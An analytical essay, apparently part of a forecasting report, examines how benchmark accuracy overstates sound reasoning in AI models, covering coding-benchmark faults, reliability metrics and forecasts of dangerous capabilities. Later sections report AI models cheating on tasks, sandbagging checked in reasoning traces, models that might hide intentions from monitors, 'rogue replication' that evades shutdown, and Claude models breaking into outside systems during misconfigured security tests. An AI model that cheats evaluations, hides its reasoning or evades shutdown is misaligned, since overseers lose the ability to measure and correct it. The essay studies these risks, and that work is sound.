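AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents newer data suggesting that more recent models speed them up. The trial method has become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. METR's staff think this probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was. The result suggests that models became more useful in practice, but it doesn't show whether the gap between tests and review narrowed.

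### Faults in the tests

The March 2026 study assumes that any change that fails the tests should be rejected. Maintainers checked this on 27 problems and found only one where a valid change had failed the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes many more such cases among the harder problems. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

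In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required particular details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, and the best score had risen by only six points in six months. A forecaster could easily have attributed the slow gains entirely to the models, when the faulty tests were part of the cause.

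Memorization, by contrast, inflates the score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's trace shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some human-written fixes, sometimes word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

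These faults make the size of METR's gap harder to interpret, though they don't remove the gap. If the tests wrongly reject more changes than the check on 27 problems suggests, maintainers would have accepted some of the work that the study counted as rejected. The agent set-up matters too, because the maintainers reviewed changes from Epoch AI's older set-up, and Epoch AI found that scores improved significantly after it upgraded in February 2026.

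OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks can't be solved as written.

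Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and an AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. The AI-assisted review found 27.4% of tasks broken in some way, which leaves 72.6% intact. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be deserved, because a correct solution can happen to match an overly strict test.

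### Grading code as a maintainer would

Newer benchmarks try to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe one built by Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The grading combines several checks:

- Tests check whether the model's code works and whether it breaks anything else.
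- The model's own tests run on the original, faulty code, where they should fail.
- A scope check looks for changes to unrelated files or unnecessary rewriting.
- A language model judges the code's quality against the maintainer's written criteria.

Maintainers mark a criterion as blocking if they would refuse any change that failed it. A change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

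In one task, the model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. This violates a blocking criterion. Someone who needs a working program today could reasonably disagree with treating it as blocking, and the mistake is closer to poor design than to a false step in an argument.

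Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more weight on thoroughness. If a bug report describes a bug in one piece of code and a related piece has the same bug, the model should fix both. Criteria like this come closer to testing sound reasoning because they catch changes that deal with the reported symptom but leave the underlying fault. The table shows six of the eight models in Cognition's comparison.

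| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

All eight models scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but spread over 28 points on version 2.0. Kimi K3, which also fell behind on research proofs, lost more than half its score, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost about a sixth. Stricter review may explain some of the spread, since the new tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. But the tasks are also bigger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code, and the comparison can't separate the effect of stricter review from that of larger tasks.

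Cognition has an interest in the results because SWE-2 is its own model. But SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on the new version, so the change didn't favour it.

A FrontierCode score gives a minimum for the share of changes that met every blocking criterion, rather than an acceptance rate, because no change can score more than 100%. At least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's changes must therefore have met every blocking criterion, and the true share is probably higher. The score also combines whether the code works with how good it is, so it can't show how many changes pass the behavioural tests but fail the other criteria. A forecaster would need that figure to compare the gap with METR's.

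The published scores also do not form a trend. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% in June on the 100 hardest tasks of the first version, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in October on a different set with stricter criteria. The dispute over acceptance rates remains open until someone grades the 2025 models and their successors on the same tasks.

### Success that doesn't repeat

A maintainer who accepts one change doesn't learn whether the model would write an acceptable one next time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of dependability in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, not software engineering tasks. They grouped their twelve measures under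 four headings.

| Property | What it covers | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether five runs of the same task give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | average of scores for results, steps and cost |
| Robustness | whether accuracy survives rephrased instructions, tool failures and changed data formats | accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
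| Predictability | whether the model's stated confidence matches its success | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | how often the model breaks rules, and how badly | 1 minus the violation rate times average severity |

The overall reliability score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

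Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Models often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others, and many still did worse with reworded instructions. Other measures improved more. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke rules much less often, though the overall reliability score doesn't count rule-breaking.

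One objection is that reliability will follow from accuracy, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues answer that current models are far from perfect accuracy. Of two equally accurate models, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that users can learn to avoid, while the other fails unpredictably. A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, for example when the user wants a range of ideas. Rabanser and colleagues agree and suggest that users drop the measures that don't suit their purpose.

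The formulas raise a harder problem, because they don't fully separate reliability from accuracy. If a model solves a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

A model that always fails gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If it improves enough to succeed in three runs out of five, its score falls to 0.04 and returns to 1 only when it succeeds every time. Progress on hard tasks can therefore temporarily lower the score. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task, but the formula could also produce that pattern.

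The predictability score has the opposite bias. A model that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores only 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Most models were already close to the maximum robustness score for tool failures and changed formats, so they had little room to improve.

The small rise in the average is therefore weak evidence about how much more slowly reliability is growing than accuracy. The evidence that models often can't repeat their own successes is stronger because it comes directly from repeated runs. However, Rabanser and colleagues tried only one agent set-up on each benchmark.

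As with altered problems, inconsistency can come from careless slips, so it doesn't show that the successful runs were unsound. Inconsistency matters most when nobody checks the work. A developer can catch the mistakes of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks, but without that review the agent would complete ten tasks in a row only about 35% of the time, assuming its failures are independent.

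## How does a forecast change when only sound work counts?

Counting only sound work lowers a forecast at every date. It may also slow the trend, depending on whether the share of sound work is changing and on the unit used to measure growth. For GPT-5.5, the leading model in the audit by Ren and colleagues, the correction amounts to a delay of about two and a half months. The delay could be much longer for a threshold close to 100%.

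### What the sound share does to growth

Let A be final-answer accuracy, v the sound share and S sound accuracy. Then

S = A × v

and the rate of change of S is

dS/dt = v·dA/dt + A·dv/dt

Sound accuracy is accuracy multiplied by the sound share, the fraction of correct answers reached through sound reasoning, so it can grow through a rise in either one. Suppose accuracy is 60% and rises by 10 points a year, and the sound share is 75%. If the share stays constant, sound accuracy rises by 7.5 points a year. If the share also rises by 5 points a year, that initially adds another 3 points a year, and sound accuracy grows faster than accuracy, at 10.5 points a year compared with 10.

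Dividing by S gives relative growth:

(dS/dt)/S = (dA/dt)/A + (dv/dt)/v

When the share v is constant, the last term is zero and both series grow by the same percentage. If v is also below 1, sound accuracy gains fewer percentage points than accuracy, even though the reasoning behind correct answers is no worse than before.

The sound share, v, also caps sound accuracy, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If v stays at 75%, sound accuracy will never reach 80%, however fast accuracy improves.

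The assumption that the sound share stays constant can be questioned in the same way as METR's time horizon trend. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin says that people commonly defend the trend by arguing that METR's human working times may be wrong but are all wrong in the same way. Witkin replies that the errors probably vary with task length. METR's own engineers fixed problems in their codebase 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired to provide baselines, and if expertise helps most on long tasks, the true curve is shallower. The sound share could similarly vary with difficulty. Ren and colleagues found far more hacking on hard problems than on easy ones, so v might be stable on a fixed benchmark and still fall as a forecast extends to harder work.

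### Does a constant share explain METR's result?

In METR's review study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score with the adjustment for human-written changes, and 15.5 points more slowly without it. These gaps imply that the test score rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18.

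Adjusted acceptance averaged 33% and test scores averaged 58%, so acceptance was 0.58 of the test score. If that share had stayed constant while test scores rose 28 points a year, acceptance would have risen about 16 points a year (0.58 × 28), a difference of 12 points. METR found a smaller difference, so a constant share is more than enough to explain it. The same is true of the unadjusted figures, where a constant share would produce a difference of about 17 points and METR found 15.5.

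The sample is too small to show that the share was constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 changes that passed the tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63. If acceptance was flat between those models, as *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues, the accepted share of passing changes must have fallen by about a fifth, for example from 40% to 32%. The standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so METR's study could easily have missed such a fall.

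### Points, ratios and log-odds

A gain of one percentage point means different things at different levels. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Statisticians often use log-odds instead:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% is about 1, 88% is about 2, and 27% is about −1. On this scale, a step from 98% to 99% is as large as one from 1% to 2%, and about 18 times as large as one from 50% to 51%. Log-odds are also the natural unit for the Epoch Capabilities Index because, in the formula used by Ho and colleagues, a model whose capability grows at a steady rate gains log-odds at a steady rate on any one benchmark.

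The table applies all three units to OpenAI models in the audit by Ren and colleagues. It uses derivation-adjusted accuracy as a proxy for sound accuracy, although this measure excludes some hacks that were conclusive.

| Models compared | Unit of growth | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 | level | 10.1% → 48.1% | 5.7% → 38.0% |
| | points | **38.0** | 32.3 |
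| | ratio | 4.8 | **6.7** |
| | log-odds | 2.11 | **2.32** |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | level | 19.6% → 48.1% | 15.8% → 38.0% |
| | points | **28.5** | 22.2 |
| | ratio | **2.45** | 2.41 |
| | log-odds | **1.34** | 1.18 |

From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, accuracy gained more points than sound accuracy, but sound accuracy grew more by the other two measures. The sound share rose from 56% to 79%, which accounts for about 6.6 of the 32.3 points that sound accuracy gained. The rest came from more correct answers.

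From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose more than sound accuracy in every unit. The sound share fell only from 81% to 79%, so the two measures grew by almost the same ratio, as the formula predicts. Even with a constant share, sound accuracy grows more slowly in log-odds, because accuracy is closer to 100%, where each point adds more log-odds. If the share had stayed at 81%, sound accuracy would have gained 1.22 log-odds, so most of its shortfall would still have appeared.

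The second comparison is also less reliable, because the stricter voting rule for members of the judging panel probably inflates GPT-5.2's sound share. If that share was really below 71%, sound accuracy gained more log-odds than accuracy in this comparison too. The voting rule can matter a good deal. On a shared sample of 300 solutions, a majority of the three judges flagged 29.5%, while all three flagged only 22.0%.

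Log-odds are a conventional measure of ability, not a natural one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show which model is better but not by how much. The intervals on a capability index come from the S-shaped curve that its makers assume, and another curve might fit the scores equally well but give different intervals. The essay points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be bigger than all previous progress in AI. The choice of scale also determines which series in the table grew faster.

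### From a gap to a delay

Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by expressing the gap as the time sound accuracy will take to reach today's level of accuracy. For GPT-5.5, the gap between 48.1% and 38.0% is 0.41 log-odds. At a growth rate of 2 log-odds a year, the delay is 0.41 / 2 years, or about two and a half months.

The assumed rate comes from the first comparison. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is dated 23 April 2026, so accuracy rose by 2.11 log-odds in about a year. That may overstate how fast the best models improve, because Ren and colleagues included GPT-4.1 as a deliberately weak reference. At 1 log-odds a year, the delay would be five months. Accuracy rose faster between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5, at more than 3 log-odds a year, which would cut the delay to about a month and a half.

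This can be roughly checked without a scale. Accuracy in this series passed 38% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which were released less than five months apart. Anyone who treated accuracy as sound accuracy would therefore have dated the 38% mark less than five months too early.

Grader error affects the delay about as much as the growth rate does. The two corrections described earlier for the panel's mistakes put GPT-5.5's sound accuracy at 44% and 34%. With growth of 2 log-odds a year, the delay is 1.1 or 3.6 months, respectively. Even that range assumes that the panel makes the same mistakes on GPT-5.5's correct answers as it did on the expert-labelled solutions from other models.

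The threshold matters most. In the next table, the sound share stays at GPT-5.5's 79% and accuracy grows by 2 log-odds a year.

| Threshold | Accuracy needed for sound accuracy to reach it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 48% | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 63% | 3.3 months |
| 60% | 76% | 4.5 months |
| 70% | 89% | 7.2 months |
| 75% | 95% | 11 months |
| 80% | more than 100% | no date until the share rises |

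A short delay at today's level is therefore little help in forecasting near-perfect performance, which depends on whether the sound share will rise. That share rose between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, and proof scores on olympiad problems have risen to nearly 100%, so a permanent ceiling at 79% is unlikely.

The delay looks longer for software. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 50 minutes if passing the tests counts as success, and 8 minutes if maintainers must approve the work, a gap of 2.6 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, which makes the delay about 11 months. The delay varies widely by model. It is about four months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose horizons were 4 and 2 minutes, and about 18 months for GPT-5, whose horizons were 39 and 2 minutes.

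These figures are weak because METR's fitted curve rises towards 100% on short enough tasks whatever the data, so it gives a 50% horizon even when a model has none. Before the adjustment for human-written changes, maintainers accepted only about 39% of the changes that passed the tests. If that share applied to tasks of every length, even a model that passed every test would win approval only 39% of the time, so it would have no 50% horizon. The 8-minute estimate makes sense only if maintainers accept a larger share of passing changes on short tasks.

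### When the measuring instrument changes

All of these calculations compare models from different dates, so they assume that the tests and graders stayed the same, but both change often. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, while the newer set gives 131. With the older figure, the 11-month delay for Claude Sonnet 4.5 becomes more than 14 months.

To join two versions of a test, analysts take models scored on both and fit a line relating the new scores to the old ones. If the slope is 1, the versions differ only by a constant and growth rates carry over. With any other slope, the same models appear to improve at a different speed on the new version. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted such a line to seven systems with both old and new METR horizons. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to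 1.390), so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

The slope can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 in log-odds, 1.312 in percentage points and 1.984 in logarithms of the score. Only the log-odds result resembles a constant shift, and even that is uncertain, because the tests differ in content as well as difficulty. With so few shared systems, these comparisons could reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by at least about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 systems, or fewer if their scores covered a wide range.

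Costa's larger aim was to find out whether public evidence can support dated forecasts. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems and stops at 12 August 2026. Of its 71 quantitative findings, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. These 52 share tasks, procedures and methods of analysis, so a mistake in any of those could affect them all. Costa also wanted to relate capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, but only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. Most closed models lacked a compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a METR horizon.

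The sample is one researcher's selection, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. But missing overlap is a worse problem for sound reasoning than for compute. The audits by Ren and colleagues and by Yeadon and colleagues share only a few models and use different problems and definitions, so nobody can link their results into one series. Neither audit covers the models that led in late 2026.

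Changing the judge can make scores over time incomparable, even when the test stays the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the responses fixed and replaced the model that judged them. The judges were successively larger Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust improvement over the previous judge, so a larger or newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. The judge's instructions matter too. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated an unannounced change in scoring policy by keeping the same judge but giving it a harsher prompt, which told it to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two.

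*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends running the new judge on a frozen set of old outputs before using it for anything important. If its scores differ from the old judge's only by a constant, the evaluator can subtract the constant. If the ranking of the outputs has changed, subtracting a constant won't work, and the evaluator has to re-mark the old outputs. If the new judge can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones, the evaluator shouldn't publish its scores.

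### Reporting two series

Costa proposes that every dated forecast state its target, the version of the benchmark, the exact model and judge, the missing data, the dependence between sources and a plan for testing the forecast against later results. A forecast of sound reasoning would need some further information:

- accuracy and sound accuracy for each model on the same problems, with the number of solutions audited
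- the rubric, and whether it counts missing proofs, harmless slips and conclusive shortcuts as unsound
- marks from the same grader for every model, including old solutions re-marked whenever the grader changes
- the grader's error rates on a new expert-labelled sample from each generation of models
- a range of dates that includes grader error as well as uncertainty about growth.

For GPT-5.5, such a report might give an accuracy of 48% and a sound accuracy between 34% and 44%. It might also estimate that sound accuracy will take one to four months to reach 48% if it continues to grow at 2 log-odds a year. The report would state that the range comes from error rates measured on other models. Evaluators also need to keep complete solutions for re-marking, since an old model may no longer be available to run.

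Changes to the problems need similar care. After correcting its FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI entered the old and new versions in its index as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. It places benchmarks on one scale by using models that have scores on several of them. An index could include audited scores in the same way if enough models had them.

The forecast also needs a test on past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results, measured how well each predicted the following months, then added one more result and repeated the process. Forecasters could run the same procedure with and without the sound-accuracy series. If including that series didn't improve predictions of later outcomes, it wouldn't be worth producing.

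If about 80% of a model's correct answers are sound, auditors need to grade roughly 250 correct answers to estimate that share to within five percentage points, even if they make no grading errors. Olympiad marking took two and a half hours per solution, and at that rate auditing one model would take more than 600 hours. Measuring a trend takes far more work, because auditors would need about 1,100 correct solutions from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change between them. They could grade fewer if both models solved the same problems, or if a model judged the solutions and experts checked a smaller sample.

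### When plain accuracy is enough

Checking whether an answer is correct is easier and less subjective than also checking whether the reasoning behind it is sound, so a forecaster who adds an audit of the reasoning may replace a known bias with a less stable measurement.

Accuracy may also contain most of the useful information. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard of twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that need several tools. Across the 96 model configurations with all twelve scores, one common factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. Zhu then hid each professional benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement reversed with a different family of prediction methods.

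If one general capability drives most scores, sound accuracy probably rises with the others. However, the twelve benchmarks didn't include sound accuracy, and part of the agreement between them comes from release dates, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the common factor's share fell to 59.6%, although the drop was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

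Across Ren and colleagues' 11 models, accuracy accounts for about 97% of the variation in derivation-adjusted accuracy. Some of that is automatic, because every clean correct answer also counts towards accuracy. Among the six most accurate models, which score between 42% and 48%, accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Six models are too few for a precise figure, but the drop makes sense because differences in the sound share, which varies from 76% to 92%, hardly matter when accuracy ranges from 10% to 48% but can easily reorder models that are a few points apart.

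Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to progress over several years, but a poor guide to which of two leading models reasons better. No study has yet compared accuracy and audited scores as predictors of real outcomes. The close link between benchmark scores and time horizons doesn't show which predicts better, because both measures depend on automatic checks. A fairer test would compare how well audited scores and accuracy predict outcomes that aren't marked against an answer key, such as whether experts accept a research plan.

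There is some reason to doubt that accuracy trends extend to work that is hard to check. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and training can reward correct ones. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no external tools, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could have missed one. Still, a forecaster who applies the faster trend to work that is hard to check assumes that progress sped up there too.

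## What follows for forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

Developers and evaluators use capability forecasts to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Counting only successes reached through sound reasoning can understate the danger, because an attacker who can try a thousand bad ideas on a computer network needs only one that works. Sound reasoning matters more in a laboratory, where an error may stay hidden for weeks and ruin the work that depends on it.

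### From a threshold to a date

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities work like other capability forecasts, except that the threshold is a level of ability that would call for action. For example, METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used two thresholds. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and the other was "rogue replication", in which a model acquires and keeps the resources to run itself and evades shutdown. METR used the model's time horizon as its indicator for both, and estimated it at 162 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

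METR then estimated how far OpenAI could get in six months. It resampled its data many times and used each sample to estimate the model's horizon and the growth rate for OpenAI's models. It started each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model privately before the release. Only 2.5% of the projections for April 2026 exceeded a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most reasonable variants of the method would stay below 20 hours, which it judged too low for either threshold.

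Part of the argument depends on how much people can trust the model's work. If reviewing AI-written code takes 20% as long as writing it by hand, developers can't work more than five times faster, however quick the model is. METR argued that careful review takes more than 10% of the time needed to write the code in at least some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require models reliable enough to work with almost no review.

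New results soon raised doubts about the forecast's upper bound. Early in 2026, METR estimated the newest Claude model's time horizon at about 12 hours. By June, METR (2026) was reporting that agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. These tasks involve recreating complex programs without seeing their source code. Neither result refutes the forecast, which concerned OpenAI's models and a 50% success rate on METR's own mix of tasks. But they show that a six-month bound can provide little time to prepare.

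### Cheating and hidden intentions

METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to search 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures rather than passes reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. That is roughly half a doubling, or two to three and a half months of progress at the doubling times METR considered.

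METR also calculated the horizon with the cheating counted as success and seven faulty tasks removed. The result was 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, which was still too low to change the conclusion. Forecasters could treat unsound reasoning the same way, running the forecast with and without a discount for it and checking whether the decision changes.

METR also read reasoning traces, but to look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) rather than to check whether the steps were valid. It found none in 81 traces, 31 of which came from AI research tasks. In an earlier test, its monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. At that rate, if the model had sandbagged in a tenth of the research runs and revealed it in the trace, METR would have had about a 92% chance of catching at least one case.

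The sample was therefore large enough for METR to detect sandbagging that was visible in the traces and frequent enough to distort the estimate. METR couldn't detect sandbagging this way if the model kept its intentions out of the trace, so it relied on OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The assessment depended on the traces being faithful, whether or not their steps were valid.

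### Risk reports in 2026

By mid-2026, METR's tasks could no longer show what the best models were unable to do. In a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 that June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound. Some of the remaining evidence came from the quality of the model's work. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

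Developers now also publish risk reports, which argue that the danger from their models is acceptably low. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk from misaligned autonomous actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) revised the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Its case on misalignment consists of eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

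Outside reviewers have questioned the arguments more than the conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. That assurance holds only as long as the capability forecast is accurate.

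In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check that judgement in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

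Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Cotra also thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI will suddenly produce much more powerful ones. If Cotra is right, even correcting perfectly for unsound reasoning would remove only a small part of the uncertainty.

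### When checking is cheap

In much of computer security, a failed attempt costs little and the attacker finds out quickly whether it worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. A success matters just as much if it came from a lucky guess as from careful analysis. The best of many attempts is therefore the right measure for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, although a forecaster interested in sound reasoning has reason to distrust it.

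Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real break-ins in which Claude models acted on a false premise. The instructions for a set of security tests told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained access to other organisations' systems. An auditor could give the models' reasoning a lower score for accepting the premise, but this would not make the break-ins any less serious. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions, so the incidents are evidence of the models' capabilities but not of what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

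Attempts aren't always free, because a failure may alert the defender. If each failed attempt has a probability *d* of ending the attack for good, the chance of eventual success is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If *p* is 5%, an attacker who runs a 1% risk of discovery after each failure eventually succeeds 84% of the time. That falls to 34% at a 10% risk and to under 10% at a 50% risk. An attacker facing an alert defender has to succeed within the first few attempts, which makes sound reasoning valuable again.

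### Twenty steps

Many dangerous projects would require getting every step right in a long series. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the series 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If someone catches and repairs nine in ten of the errors, each step ends up right 99.5% of the time and the success rate rises to 90%. The table extends the calculation.

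| Steps right at first | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |

A model that gets 90% of steps right, and whose user repairs nine in ten of its errors, does as well as one that gets 99% right with no repairs. To judge the danger, a forecaster therefore needs to know both how often the model makes mistakes and how easily the user would notice them.

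As with long proofs, a small gain in the success rate of each step can greatly raise the success rate of the whole series. METR notes that work that is hard to check and must not fail may need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. For a task with 20 steps, that requires a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

Assuming that errors are independent can make the estimated success rate too low or too high. If one misunderstanding ruins all 20 steps in 5% of attempts and the model makes no other errors, each step is still right 95% of the time, but the whole series succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. But errors that share a cause are also less likely to be repaired, because whoever holds the misconception will also miss its consequences. Checkers can be fooled too, as graders are when flawed reasoning leads to the answer they expect. Catching nine errors in ten is plausible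 when a program reports each failure immediately, but much less plausible when the first sign of trouble comes weeks later.

### A forecast tied to a virology test

In biology, researchers have compared forecasts with both test scores and laboratory results. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

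AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, developed with 57 virologists. The score depends on the answers chosen, not on the reasoning behind them.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. These participants' predicted dates were at least five years too late, so a warning based on them would have come late.

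The risk did not necessarily rise to 1.5% immediately. The study asked participants, most of whom expected the result after 2030, to imagine it happening in early 2026. If AI passes the test that early, it is probably ahead of expectations in other ways too, so some of the fivefold increase may reflect those other abilities. The higher figure also depends on how much a high score translates into help with laboratory work.

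### What novices achieved in the laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI multiplied novices' odds of answering computer-based biology questions correctly by 4.16, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a benchmark of long-form virology questions, on which novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

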